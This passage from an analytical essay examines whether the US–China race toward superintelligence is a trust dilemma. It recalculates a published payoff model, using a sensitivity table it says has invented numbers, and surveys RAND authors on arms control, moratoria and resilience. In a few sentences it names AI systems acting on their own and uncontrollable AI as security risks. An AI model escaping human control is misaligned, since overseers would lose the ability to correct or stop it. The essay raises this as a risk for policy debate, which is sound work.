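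One paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In its model, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two numbers, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough.

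That comforting result depends on the payoffs. Someone who thinks a lead is decisive is unlikely to agree that being left behind is only one point worse than racing. The other rows below use invented numbers and keep the payoff for mutual restraint at 10.

| Assumption | Left behind | Both race | Race alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's numbers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11% |
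| Being left behind is a disaster | −100 | 1 | 2 | 93% |
| A race between two states is nearly as bad | −100 | −80 | 2 | 71% |
| Winning is dangerous too | −100 | −80 | −40 | 29% |

The fourth row is closest to their written argument, since they think war, loss of control or a coup could ruin the winner too. It still requires more trust than their own numbers do. For a reader who thinks the winner would be fairly safe, something near the second row fits better, and there only almost perfect inspections would be enough. Whether the claim leads to racing or restraint therefore depends heavily on how dangerous winning would be.

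### The case for keeping a lead anyway

In the first part of the trap, Katzke and Futerman say there is no reason to race rivals who do not yet take superintelligence seriously. Supporters of a lead can reply that a government might want to finish before its rivals do, and Aschenbrenner assumed that China eventually would. This only works if the project stays secret, or at least looks harmless, until the end, which seems unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres.

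They can also doubt that inspections would work. Katzke and Futerman rely on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when it is not widely used in the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need the largest computing clusters. But in a chapter for RAND, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look the same and are spread through both economies. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by using separate hardware.

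Both views could be correct, since one is about giant training projects and the other is about AI in general. But Katzke and Futerman concede that shrinking clusters would also be a problem for their treaty, and add that developers might learn to train one model across many sites.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would ban, and they expect states to break a treaty that nobody can enforce. They want each country to stay competitive by making its own chips and drones, while the threat of sabotage stops anyone from trying for a monopoly. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could instead lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

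Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection for a faster and more open AI race. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each government has to guess what the other can do, and that such a race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, answers in the same collection that companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which is difficult to arrange between governments that each think a secret might win the race.

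RAND analysts disagree about how much to fear a decisive lead. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed the sudden appearance of "decisive wonder weapons" as one of five hard security problems that AGI might create. The others were a shift in the balance of power, non-experts gaining weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and general instability. Fearon, assessing the same list, judged the wonder weapons and the shift in power too unlikely to justify an intense arms race. He was more worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, a danger the United States and China might have a common interest in reducing.

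In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame much of the danger on the expectation that the first country to build AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They advise the United States to make its AI industry resilient without slowing progress, so that an attack on it would achieve less. Katzke and Futerman also accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

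This middle position fits the evidence better than an all-out race does. It keeps the economic benefits of using AI widely, and it does not require Washington to know whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. Resilience also makes a rival's lead less decisive, because a country that can repair its networks quickly and keep its nuclear forces safe gives the leader less time to exploit an advantage. But resilience does nothing to stop competing companies from building an AI that none of them can control.
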